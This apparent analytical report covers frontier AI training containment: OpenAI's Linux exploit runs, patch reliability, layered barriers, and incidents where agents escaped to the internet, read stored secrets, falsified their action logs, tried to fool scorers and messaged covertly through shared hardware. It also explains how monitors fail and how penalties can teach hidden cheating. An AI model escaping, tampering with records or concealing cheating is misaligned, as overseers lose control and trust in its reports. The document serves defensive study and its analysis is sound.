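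AI companies face a similar problem with their own code. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Clinton says review has to grow at the same pace or it becomes the bottleneck. Claude does much of the reviewing, but people still give final approval.

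### OpenAI's Linux run

The October run shows most clearly how much the gap between these steps has grown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user's programs can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group searched those parts and returned the 2,308 candidates. Other agents tried to trigger each candidate on isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 of them, or about 75%, in 30 hours.

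The agents then used the most promising flaws to build exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. After grouping the exploits that relied on the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws, 41% of the original candidates. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per flaw. The agents also wrote a patch for each flaw.

OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the developers who maintain each part of the kernel. An early run shows why this review is needed: 20 of the 200 successful exploits the agents claimed had worked through a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to be testing. OpenAI has since added an independent check for this error.

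The scan and manual analysis took ten days. By the end, 61 of the 948 flaws (6.4%) had patches in the project's main code. Another 43 (4.5%) had patches waiting to be added, and developers were reporting and publicly discussing 299 more (31.5%). If these groups don't overlap, the other 545 flaws (57.5%) had reached none of these stages.

The 6.4% is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work, because the ten days include time OpenAI spent analyzing flaws before reporting them. OpenAI was also sending the most serious flaws first, as the Linux community had suggested. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. Somebody already knew about the other 360, so some of the 61 patches may not have resulted from OpenAI's reports. Those 360 flaws apparently still worked against the latest kernel when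 OpenAI tested it, which also suggests that repair is slow.

The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches by 5 November, about three weeks after the run. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, counts a flaw as patched once a model has written a patch for it, but a patch protects users only after maintainers accept it and users install it. TechRadar also compared OpenAI's report to guerrilla marketing for its next security model. Nearly all of these figures come from OpenAI, though anyone can check the patches that reach the public kernel.

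A company repairing its own systems has advantages over the people who maintain Linux. It employs its reviewers, so it can move them off other work. It controls the machines, so it can install a repair the same day, and it can shut down a training environment until the repair is ready if it is willing to delay the run. Its patch only has to work on its own set-up, whereas a Linux patch has to work on many kinds of phones, laptops and servers. It can also keep the repair private.

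But the company's systems contain a lot of software that other people wrote. The package server that agents got out through in July was a JFrog product, and most of the machines that run AI workloads depend on the Linux kernel. A company can patch its own copy of open-source software without waiting for a release, if it is willing to do the maintainers' work of checking the patch. It usually has to wait for the vendor to patch a commercial product.

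### How long a backlog takes to clear

Amodei says in his November essay, as quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this is representative of what AI is finding across the industry. We can't tell from the total alone how serious the issues were or how long they took to fix.

A simple model shows what the time depends on:

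clearing time = newly exposed flaws ÷ (fixes per day − new flaws per day)

The newly exposed flaws were already in the systems, but nobody could find them until a stronger model arrived. Later changes to the software introduce the new flaws. The table uses a backlog of 18,000, and all the daily rates are invented.

| Fixes per day | New flaws per day | Days to clear 18,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 120 |
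| 500 | 50 | 40 |
| 200 | 150 | 360 |
| 200 | 200 | never |

Going from 200 to 500 fixes a day cuts the time to a third, because in both cases the first 50 fixes each day only offset new flaws. The third row shows what could happen to a company that starts writing much more code without improving its checks. The slowest step limits the number of fixes per day. If models can write 1,000 patches a day but people can review only 200, the company fixes 200 flaws a day.

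OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol 77 days after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra 56 days after that. A company that needed 40 days to fix its backlog would finish within either interval. One that needed 120 days would still have 9,600 flaws left after 56 days. If a new model exposed another 18,000 flaws every 56 days, that company's backlog would grow by 9,600 each time. To finish in 56 days with 50 new flaws a day, it would need to fix about 370 a day.

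Release dates are only a rough guide to how long a developer has to fix flaws. A developer has a model before the public does, so it can use the model to find and fix flaws before release. But the model runs inside the developer's systems during training, and it may learn to find a flaw there before anyone has asked it to look for one. The developer therefore has to fix the flaws that matter for containment before the model can exploit them, which may be well before release.

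A company that fixes the worst flaws first can reduce the danger long before it clears the whole backlog. If 10% of the 18,000 flaws and 10% of the new ones were serious, a team making 200 fixes a day could clear the serious ones in about nine days. This only works if the company ranks the flaws correctly. The Tribune reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI launched on 5 November, found that 30 known flaws in the Firefox browser were more severe than people had thought. Several lesser flaws can also add up to a serious one. OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped their virtual machines by combining flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

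### How a stronger model reopens the backlog

Clearing a backlog removes the flaws that current models and people can find. The next model may find more flaws in unchanged software by following a longer chain of causes through the code or trying combinations that earlier models missed.

CyberScoop reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in Firefox 148. Mozilla went on to harden the browser with several generations of frontier models, but GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 more previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as highly severe. The second figure includes only severe flaws, so the drop from 271 to 81 doesn't show that Firefox is running out of flaws.

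The Linux figures support the same conclusion. In July, OpenAI spent $513,690 on a run with GPT-5.6 Sol and got working exploits for 166 flaws. In October, it spent 2.4 times as much and got exploits for 5.7 times as many flaws. Higher spending explains some of the increase, but the cost per exploited flaw also fell from about $3,100 to $1,279, on what The Tribune describes as the same testing system.

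A stronger model can also make a known bug more dangerous. In a sample of 166 exploits from the October run, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they asked. One of these techniques might make it possible to exploit a bug that a careful reviewer had judged harmless, so the company would have to reassess flaws it had already ranked.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the security expert Alex Stamos on two possible outcomes. In the optimistic one, models are one step past human ability, and there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" to find and fix. In the pessimistic one, every release brings new classes of flaws nobody had imagined.

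The age of many flaws supports the optimistic view. Anthropic says that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers introduced these flaws slowly over decades, so a fast enough effort could in principle fix them all.

The duplicate reports that annoyed Torvalds are another hopeful sign. If many people search the same code with the same tools and keep finding the same bugs, those tools probably can't find many more there. But a better model may find bugs that the current tools all miss.

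### Patches that don't fix the flaw

OpenAI considers automated patch writing "essential to secure software at the pace required", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. If models could write reliable patches, reviewers would have much less to do. The password-manager company 1Password tested how reliable model-written patches are.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix six serious flaws in widely used open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. All six were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the real patches in training, and each needed changes in several places. The models worked under a range of conditions, some of which let them test their fixes and try again. Both models graded the results,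 and the researchers averaged their grades so that neither model was the only judge of its own work.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives updated results from 6,480 attempts by models to fix flaws. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the real patch. Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the flaw without breaking anything, and 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

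Some prompts deliberately included wrong information to imitate developers' mistakes. Correct, carefully checked guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and incorrect guidance lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. They blocked a known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place, so a better attacker might find another route.

These numbers probably understate what the best current systems can do. The six flaws were difficult by design, results varied widely between them, and both models are older than the one OpenAI used in October. 1Password also accepts that its constraints may have held back tools built for patching. Models in OpenAI's Linux run had instructions to follow the style of nearby code, run checks and look for variants of the same flaw. OpenAI believes that AI-written patches can be correct and robust "with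 human expert-guided iteration", as quoted in The Indian Express, but 1Password tested patches that models produced without expert help.

A clean fix costs little to produce. Each attempt and its automated check cost between $2 and $3, so at a 26% success rate, a company would pay about $10 on average for a clean fix if the attempts were independent. It is harder to tell which of the roughly four patches is the clean one. Anthropic told 1Password that patch writing has outpaced verification. It recommended testing patches by running them instead of only reading them, and having experts in the particular code do the final review.

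Skipping that review would save less time than it appears to. Suppose a company in the backlog model installed 200 unreviewed patches a day and 53.9% of them failed, as in 1Password's tests. It would record 200 fixes a day but actually fix only 92 flaws. With 50 new flaws a day, clearing the backlog of 18,000 would take about 14 months instead of four.

### Repairs that arrive too late

Developers can fix a flaw without the fix reaching users. A flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, allowed attackers to run their own code on affected systems by sending them malicious data. Brotli's developers fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security problem, but they didn't release a new version. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI found the flaw while its agents were testing its defences during the autumn pause. Updated versions came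 out only after OpenAI told the developers.

The fix went unused for more than six months because no one had ranked it as urgent. A company that installed every official release on the day it came out would still have been exposed.

Publishing a fix before users receive it has its own danger, because the fix shows where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested how quickly a model could exploit such fixes. They gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model had up to 48 hours to turn them into a working attack on the current version of Firefox.

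GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and earlier tests, and the fastest took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which leaves attackers several days. The same approach failed against Chrome after similar spending, although the researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October.

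If this holds for other software, finding and publishing fixes faster can increase the danger for anyone who installs them slowly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner.

AI developers also rely on outside software in their own systems. SecurityWeek reports that the publicly known flaw OpenAI's agents exploited inside the company's research systems on 19 July was in the Linux kernel. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training, so they can't look up the latest fixes there. But a frontier model may not need to if it can find the flaw in the code on its own.

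### Running ahead of new reports

There are signs that developers can fix flaws faster than models find them, at least where a project has enough skilled people. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 bugs in June, and more in 2026 than in the previous eight years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026).

Torvalds was also more optimistic by November. On the 8th he passed on a message from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of the kernel that lets small programs run safely inside it. Starovoitov said that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* reports that Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point but might be starting to move toward it.

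LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* notes that the announcement contained no counts, so it is a promising claim and not yet a measured trend. It also suggests that BPF might be first because its developers have used AI for some time to review changes before accepting them. A bug caught at that stage never becomes a report. In the backlog model, this lowers the number of new flaws per day, which helps as much as fixing the same number of extra flaws. An AI company that writes most of its code with AI could benefit a great deal from the same practice, provided the reviewing model catches the writing model's mistakes.

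BPF's maintainers may still have to start again when the next model comes out. But if each new model exposed fewer old flaws than the last, the work would get easier, even with frequent releases. Nobody has published counts of the flaws that successive models find in the same software with the same search budget, which would show whether this is happening.

### Removing a service instead of patching it

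Sam Altman said it may be "too hard to patch every bug one by one" across the whole supply chain, and he expects the industry will need new ways to fix them, according to TechRadar's *'AI is not creating the problem'*. The scale of the work supports his view. Oracle, whose co-chief executive was on stage with him, had recently fixed about 3,000 issues in a single quarterly update.

One alternative to patching a service is to remove it, as OpenAI did in the autumn. If a training environment has no package server, an agent can't escape through a flaw in one, even a flaw that nobody has found. Removing a service clears all its flaws from the backlog at once and prevents it from adding new ones later. Developers also don't have to check whether a patch works.

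A company can't do this with software the environment can't run without, such as the operating system. It can only strip that software down to the essential parts. OpenAI tested its agents against a stripped-down kernel, adapted from one Google uses in a bug-hunting competition, with extra protections and fewer parts that a user can reach. The agents still built 21 working exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, compared with $1,279 on the ordinary kernel. This search was smaller than the one on the ordinary kernel and may have found only the easiest flaws, so the true cost difference could be larger. But stripping the kernel down did not make exploits expensive, and a company that relies on such a kernel would still have to keep repairing it.

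## Whether containment can hold against flaws nobody has found yet

Since even a stripped-down kernel kept yielding exploits, a developer can't rely on any single piece of software to contain a frontier model. The developer can instead set up several barriers, so that a model that gets through one still faces the next. Security engineers call this defence in depth. An unknown flaw then does limited harm, unless it opens several barriers at once.

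OpenAI's containment had little depth in July, when control of one shared package server was enough to give an agent internet access. One lesson OpenAI lists from the incident is that security controls must be independent of one another, whether they prevent attacks, detect them or limit the damage. By mid-August, OpenAI was rebuilding its network controls so that compromising one task or supporting service would not be enough to give a model internet access.

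### Three barriers and a stored copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the design that came out of this work. The design has three main barriers, which OpenAI listed again in November.

The innermost layer of containment is the sandbox, which restricts the model's privileges. It lets programs the model runs open certain files and use certain tools, and blocks their other requests.

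The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, software that imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. Models now find kernel flaws easily, and programs in an ordinary container share the host computer's kernel, so an agent that exploits such a flaw may take over that computer and everything else running on it. Inside a virtual machine, the same exploit gives the agent control of only that virtual machine. To reach the host computer, it needs another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine.

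The third barrier cuts off the whole cluster, the computers that do the training, from the internet. An agent that broke out of its virtual machine would control a real computer at OpenAI, but that computer shouldn't be able to reach an outside website either.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that many of OpenAI's recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf. These models still need to practise browsing, so OpenAI built its "offline world", a large collection of saved and indexed web content in which they can learn to search, browse and operate applications without touching live websites. Even if models learn less this way, it removes the main reason for connecting them to the internet. Anthropic has also switched off live web access for its internal evaluations,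 according to TechCentral.ie.

An offline world also has weak points. The software that serves the stored pages can have flaws, and the model uses it constantly. A task can also call for a page or file that nobody saved. The trouble with the package server began in May with an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't access, and gaps in the stored web could give later agents a similar reason to look elsewhere.

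The design also limits which agents can communicate with each other. In July, one agent's discovery was soon available to about 1,200 others through the message board. If agents can't pass on what they learn, a lucky find by one of them is less likely to turn into a mass escape.

Business Standard reports that OpenAI kept some connections after July for metrics, logging and authentication. Some of these serve safety directly, because people can't supervise a run without information from it. But any service that a model can reach from inside and that also connects to the outside is a possible way out.

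*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that physically separating the computers from the internet would require research teams at data centres around the world. He doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. The article also describes a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who thought that sandboxing is harder than the public assumes but still tractable.

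The article also quotes OpenAI's standard for itself, which is that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". The word "always" makes this standard demanding, but "arbitrary" narrows it, since a model that misused one narrow connection might not have arbitrary access. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't described what those safeguards would be.

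### When layers multiply

Suppose that each of three barriers fails against 1% of attempts, and that the failures are independent, so that getting through one barrier makes it no easier to get through the others. The chance that an attempt gets through all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If models made 50,000 attempts a day, a single barrier would let 500 through every day, while three would let one through about every 20 days. None of the three has to be very good. This is why layers are attractive when nobody can find all the flaws in any one of them.

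Now suppose that one attempt in 1,000 makes use of something that defeats all three barriers, such as a stolen administrator key. Call this shared chance c, and the separate failure rates p₁, p₂ and p₃:

chance of escape = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If c is 0.1%, the chance of escape is just over 0.1%, or about 50 escapes a day. That is about a thousand times the rate we got by simply multiplying the three barriers' failure rates. Adding a fourth barrier would make almost no difference if the key opened that one too, so the developer would do better to get rid of the key.

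Several failures in the 2026 incidents had shared causes. In July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the package server, and on July 19, keys left over from the earlier attack helped agents get into other systems. Shared software can have the same effect if a sandbox and the computer outside it both depend on the Linux kernel. A shared assumption can also make several precautions fail together. Anthropic and its partner Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were online, and as long as nobody checked, every precaution that assumed the machines were offline was useless.

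Multiplying the barriers' failure rates also assumes that an agent has to start over whenever it fails. If each barrier gives way once in 100 tries on average, an agent that keeps its position after each success needs about 300 tries to get through three barriers, because it can work on them one at a time. If any failure sends it back to the start, it needs about a million. The difference comes from whatever forces the agent to start over, such as a rule that ends the episode and wipes the machine after a suspicious action.

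Undiscovered flaws are a practical worry with models that keep trying when they run into a limit. This persistence also makes hidden communication between agents dangerous, even when it doesn't go over the internet. If an agent has already told another how far it got, wiping its machine no longer erases that progress.

A more capable model can make all the barriers more likely to fail at once. Between July and October, the number of Linux flaws that OpenAI's models could exploit per dollar rose about 2.4 times. If a new model raised the failure rate of each of three barriers by that much, their combined failure rate would rise about 14 times, from one in a million to roughly one in 70,000. Nobody has measured such rates for a real training environment, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the protection can shrink. By the same arithmetic, halving the failure rate at each barrier would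 cut the number of escapes to an eighth.

### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI had already moved frontier training to an offline environment when a research model got out of it on 20 September. An error in setting up DNS, the service that looks up website addresses, had left a gap in the network filtering. The model gained limited access to the live internet and reached another organisation's chatbot. OpenAI says it contained the incident, according to The Straits Times.

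A safety case for such a run depends on two assumptions: that the network will keep the model off the internet, and that if the network fails, monitoring will catch the model and the run will stop before the model does much harm. On 20 September the first assumption was false, and the second was only partly true.

The monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and people took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

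Monitoring and human review therefore worked, the manual stop worked slowly, and the network filter and automatic stop failed. The sandbox and virtual machine apparently made little difference, since the route ran through a badly configured network service and the model didn't need to break out of its machine. On paper, the model faced three barriers, but a service that programs inside the sandbox are allowed to use passes through all three by design. The package server had been the same kind of route in July. Developers have to count the barriers between a model and the internet separately for each such service, and some services may have only one.

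The delay in stopping the September run is more worrying than the gap in the filter. In August, OpenAI had said that when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule applied from the moment of the alert, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the escape, but it took more than three times as long.

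A fast-moving agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's research systems had read 956 stored secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of the first warning. The September model's limited access probably did as much as the response to keep that incident small.

OpenAI explained in November that the central control it has since built, which can stop a run in 35 seconds, is part of the system that runs the models, so researchers no longer have to build a shutdown mechanism into each job. This removes one way for a stop to fail. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. In September, more than two hours passed between the start of the human review and the end of the run, and a faster stop would not have shortened whatever part of that time the staff spent deciding.

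An automatic pause would avoid the wait. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published eight days after the escape. They recommend a priority alert that contacts the person on call and automatically pauses the affected run before it leads to harm, though false alarms will also interrupt training. Unlike an undiscovered flaw, a broken stop can be found with a drill, in which the developer orders a harmless run to stop without warning the staff and times the response. A company that did this every week would know how long a stop takes before it needed one.

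### OpenAI's attack on its own barriers

During the pause, which lasted until 1 October, agents attacked OpenAI's research environment using the company's most capable hacking models, including the then forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber. The agents had orders to get past the internal barriers and make unauthorised connections to the internet. According to TechCentral.ie, the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

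These attackers had advantages over a model in ordinary training. Their whole task was to escape, whereas an ordinary agent is trying to fix a program or answer a question and may never test a barrier. They worked in teams, while the new design is meant to stop ordinary agents from cooperating without permission. They also had a very large amount of computing power to use on one problem. The exercise was therefore a much harsher test than watching a normal run for escapes.

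Besides the ways out of virtual machines and the flaws in almost every service with an outside connection, the agents found a way to pass messages between supposedly isolated machines through the hardware they shared. That hardware is another shared cause. Two virtual machines with separate operating systems and files can still run on the same processor, and they share it however carefully the software is written.

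Each barrier had holes, but the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their actions from the monitors. This result fits the theory of layered defence fairly well.

OpenAI's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, rules out only routes out that were both easy to use and hidden. There could still be a difficult route that a more patient or more capable agent might manage, or an easy route that would set off an alarm. In the second case, safety depends on how much the agent can do before somebody stops it, which was the weak point in September.

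OpenAI's repairs after the exercise included fixes to the Linux kernel and to three other open-source projects that many companies use to isolate programs: Docker's Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers. The company also added monitoring checks for agents that try to collaborate in secret.

According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI claims its monitoring currently catches all attempts to get around security. This claim is hard to verify in everyday training, because an attempt that the monitors miss may leave no other trace. Red-teaming provides better evidence, because the company ordered the attacks and can compare what its agents did with what its monitors reported. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. The weaknesses have reportedly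 been repaired, but neither group has verified this.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer tests its barriers n times and every attempt fails. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the developer may just have been lucky. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all n fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that remains believable, statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for large n,

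p ≈ 3/n

If none of n escape attempts succeeds in testing, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. After 10,000 attempts with no escapes, the bound is 0.03%. If models then make 50,000 attempts a day, the test has not ruled out an average of 15 escapes a day.

| Clean tries in the test | Upper bound on the success rate | Escapes not ruled out, at 50,000 tries a day |
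|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 a day |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.5 a day |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about one a week |
| 55,000,000 | 0.0000055% | about one a year |

The bound is an upper limit, so a system that passed 10,000 tests might never let anything out. But a developer relying on testing alone would need about 55 million tests without an escape to support a promise of no more than one escape a year at this volume.

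The agents in OpenAI's exercise made perhaps 300,000 attempts, if they used 300 billion tokens and each attempt took a million. If every attempt had failed to find an easy and hidden route, the upper bound on the escape rate would be 0.001%, which still allows one escape every two days at 50,000 tries a day. Both token figures are guesses, and attempts by a team of agents are far from independent. The developer learns little more from a thousand attempts at the same barrier than from the first fifty. But a determined red-team agent may test the barriers more thoroughly in one attempt than an ordinary agent would in a hundred. The evidence could therefore be much stronger or weaker than the formula implies.

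The bound also applies only to the system as tested. The September escape at OpenAI came from a configuration error, and an engineer can introduce another the day after a clean result. OpenAI has responded by reserving substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming. This catches many new errors like this, but a model in training may come across one first.

A harder problem is that the bound doesn't apply to a stronger model. Even if one model fails ten thousand times, a better one might succeed on its first attempt with a technique the tested model never tried, and a model in training gets better from week to week.

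OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers look for undiscovered flaws by attacking their own systems with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Developers should do a safety analysis first, since the method involves telling an unfinished model to break out, and should attack every service the model could touch, including the store of web pages. A recent checkpoint is about the best available stand-in for the model as it will be slightly later in training. Frequent tests with checkpoints should show the barriers weakening before they fail if capabilities grow smoothly, but may give no warning if a model acquires an important skill suddenly.

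For most models, a developer can test the barriers with a stronger model than the one it wants to contain. If GPT-6 Astra Cyber can't get out, a weaker model probably can't either. But at the frontier there is no stronger model to test with, because the model that most needs containing is also the best attacker anyone has. The developer can partly make up for this by giving the attackers in its tests help that the model in training lacks, such as plans of the network or ten times the computing power. Nobody knows how much help it would take to match a model one generation ahead.

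In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. An aircraft engineer can test a part until it breaks and expect the next part of the same design to behave much the same way, but an AI safety case has to deal with a different attacker each time a new model is trained.

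There is no agreed outside standard for how much testing is enough, so for now each company decides for itself what counts as a passing result. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk, especially now that risks appear during development. The institute wants to help the industry work out better practices but isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

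Based on OpenAI's evidence, models about as capable as its red-team agents would probably have trouble leaving the October environment undetected, and an obvious escape should set off an alarm quickly. That is a large improvement on July, when agents used the internet for days. But the evidence doesn't justify the "always" in OpenAI's own standard, and it will count for less as models get stronger.

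Developers can also reduce the number of escapes by making attempts rarer, even if the barriers stay the same. If a company ran a million episodes a day, the 50,000 daily attempts in these examples would mean that one episode in 20 included an attempt. If only one in 1,000 did, there would be 1,000 attempts a day, and the same 10,000 clean tests would rule out more than about one escape every three days, instead of more than 15 a day.

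## Whether models can be trained not to look for ways out

A model that looks for a way out is often repeating behavior that scored well in training. Developers can therefore lower the attempt rate, a, by changing what they reward. After July, OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL for its most capable models, and in late September it published guidelines on how developers should run such training.

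### What developers can change

One remedy is to fix broken tasks, where cheating may be the only way to score. OpenAI's guidelines recommend having agents and people check the training tasks, according to The Indian Express. ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack, had many broken tasks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the flaw the agent has to use. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks.

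Developers can also improve the grader. A program that tests the finished answer doesn't check how the agent produced it. A reward model, a separate model that scores behaviour, can also evaluate the agent's actions and mark down an answer the agent got by tampering. OpenAI is improving its reward models so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour in more kinds of tasks.

A grader that detects an attempt at unauthorised access can subtract points for it, even if the attempt fails or the final answer is correct. Training then makes the steps that led to the attempt less likely.

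Honesty training teaches an agent to report accurately what it did. One way is to ask the agent what it did and have a grader compare its answer with the logged actions. An accurate report has to get full marks even when it admits to cheating; otherwise the agent has a reason to hide it. Honesty training doesn't directly stop an agent from leaving its scope, but it helps the developer find out when one has and which tasks need repair. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, every model attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

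### How a penalty can teach concealment

Training penalizes only what the grader notices. Suppose that honest work on a broken task scores 0, a cheat that goes unnoticed scores 1, and a cheat that the grader notices costs P points. If the grader notices a share d of the cheats, then

average score for cheating = (1 − d) − d × P

Now suppose the agent can cheat openly, which the grader detects 90% of the time, or in a hidden way, which it detects 5% of the time. With a penalty of 4 points, open cheating scores −3.5 on average and hidden cheating scores 0.75. Honest work still scores 0, so training makes open cheating rare and hidden cheating common. The developer detects less cheating and may conclude that the penalty has worked.

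The table shows how large the penalty has to be before hidden cheating scores worse than honest work. In a repaired task, honest work succeeds 60% of the time. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Share of hidden cheats noticed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 5% | more than 19 |
| Repaired | 5% | more than 7 |
| Broken | 20% | more than 4 |
| Repaired | 20% | more than 1 |

Repairing the task and improving the grader both help a great deal, and help most when done together. A developer can't set the penalty at 100 points instead, because graders make mistakes. An agent that sometimes loses 100 points for a false alarm learns to avoid anything that resembles a breach, including useful work.

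An older OpenAI experiment found this kind of concealment in a model's written reasoning. GPT-4o monitored an unreleased reasoning model during training on coding tasks, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI study says punishing AI models for lying doesn't help*. The researchers found that strictly supervising the reasoning could lead a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating. The September guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning. Monitors can still read it, but the model isn't rewarded for making it look innocent.

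### What the July agents were after

The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to work out how the test was scoring them. Under their instructions, they could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they did anything else. Within about four hours of the first post on the main message board, agents there had a general way to find the correct answer to any task. They had also concluded from a published paper about the test that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify answers they had got by cheating.

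OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined. Some tried to change the programs they were supposed to attack, and others tried to falsify the record of their own actions. They broke into Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find other runs of the test there, which might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that this was the most common reason for joining the attack in the agents' reasoning, ahead of finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining shared credentials.

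At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the researchers read expressed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

In this case, agents expected a penalty for cheating and tried to hide it, much as the model above predicts. ExploitGym was a test, so its scores weren't used for training. The agents still pursued a good score very hard, which suggests a habit from earlier training, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to trace the cause by running the models themselves and searching the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour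 changes.

METR's interpretation of the agents' motive also doesn't show how often models go out of scope in ordinary use. These agents were working on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and some had enough computing budget to keep trying for days. Most people who ask a model to fix a program give it a task it can finish.

### A penalty that was already in place

The model that got onto the internet in September did so during training, and OpenAI said that "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". Rediff reproduces parts of the company's report. The task was to find information about a person who had written a blog post. When the search tool returned unrelated results, the model guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and searched a stored copy for the answer. It began testing the network only after that failed too. Like many of the July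 agents, this model started looking for other routes when the permitted one didn't work.

There are several possible reasons why the penalty didn't prevent this. Training can penalize a behaviour only after the model has done it, and if the behaviour is an escape, even the first time may be too late. Penalties for earlier attempts may not have carried over to a route the model hadn't tried. The penalty may also have been too small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

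Rare behaviour is especially hard to train away. If a model tries to get out in one episode in 100,000, a run of a million episodes contains only about ten examples to learn from. Developers can create more by building decoy tasks with a tempting but harmless way out, and OpenAI is expanding its training to cover more behaviour that could harm external systems. But a model may learn to recognise the decoys and behave well only around them.

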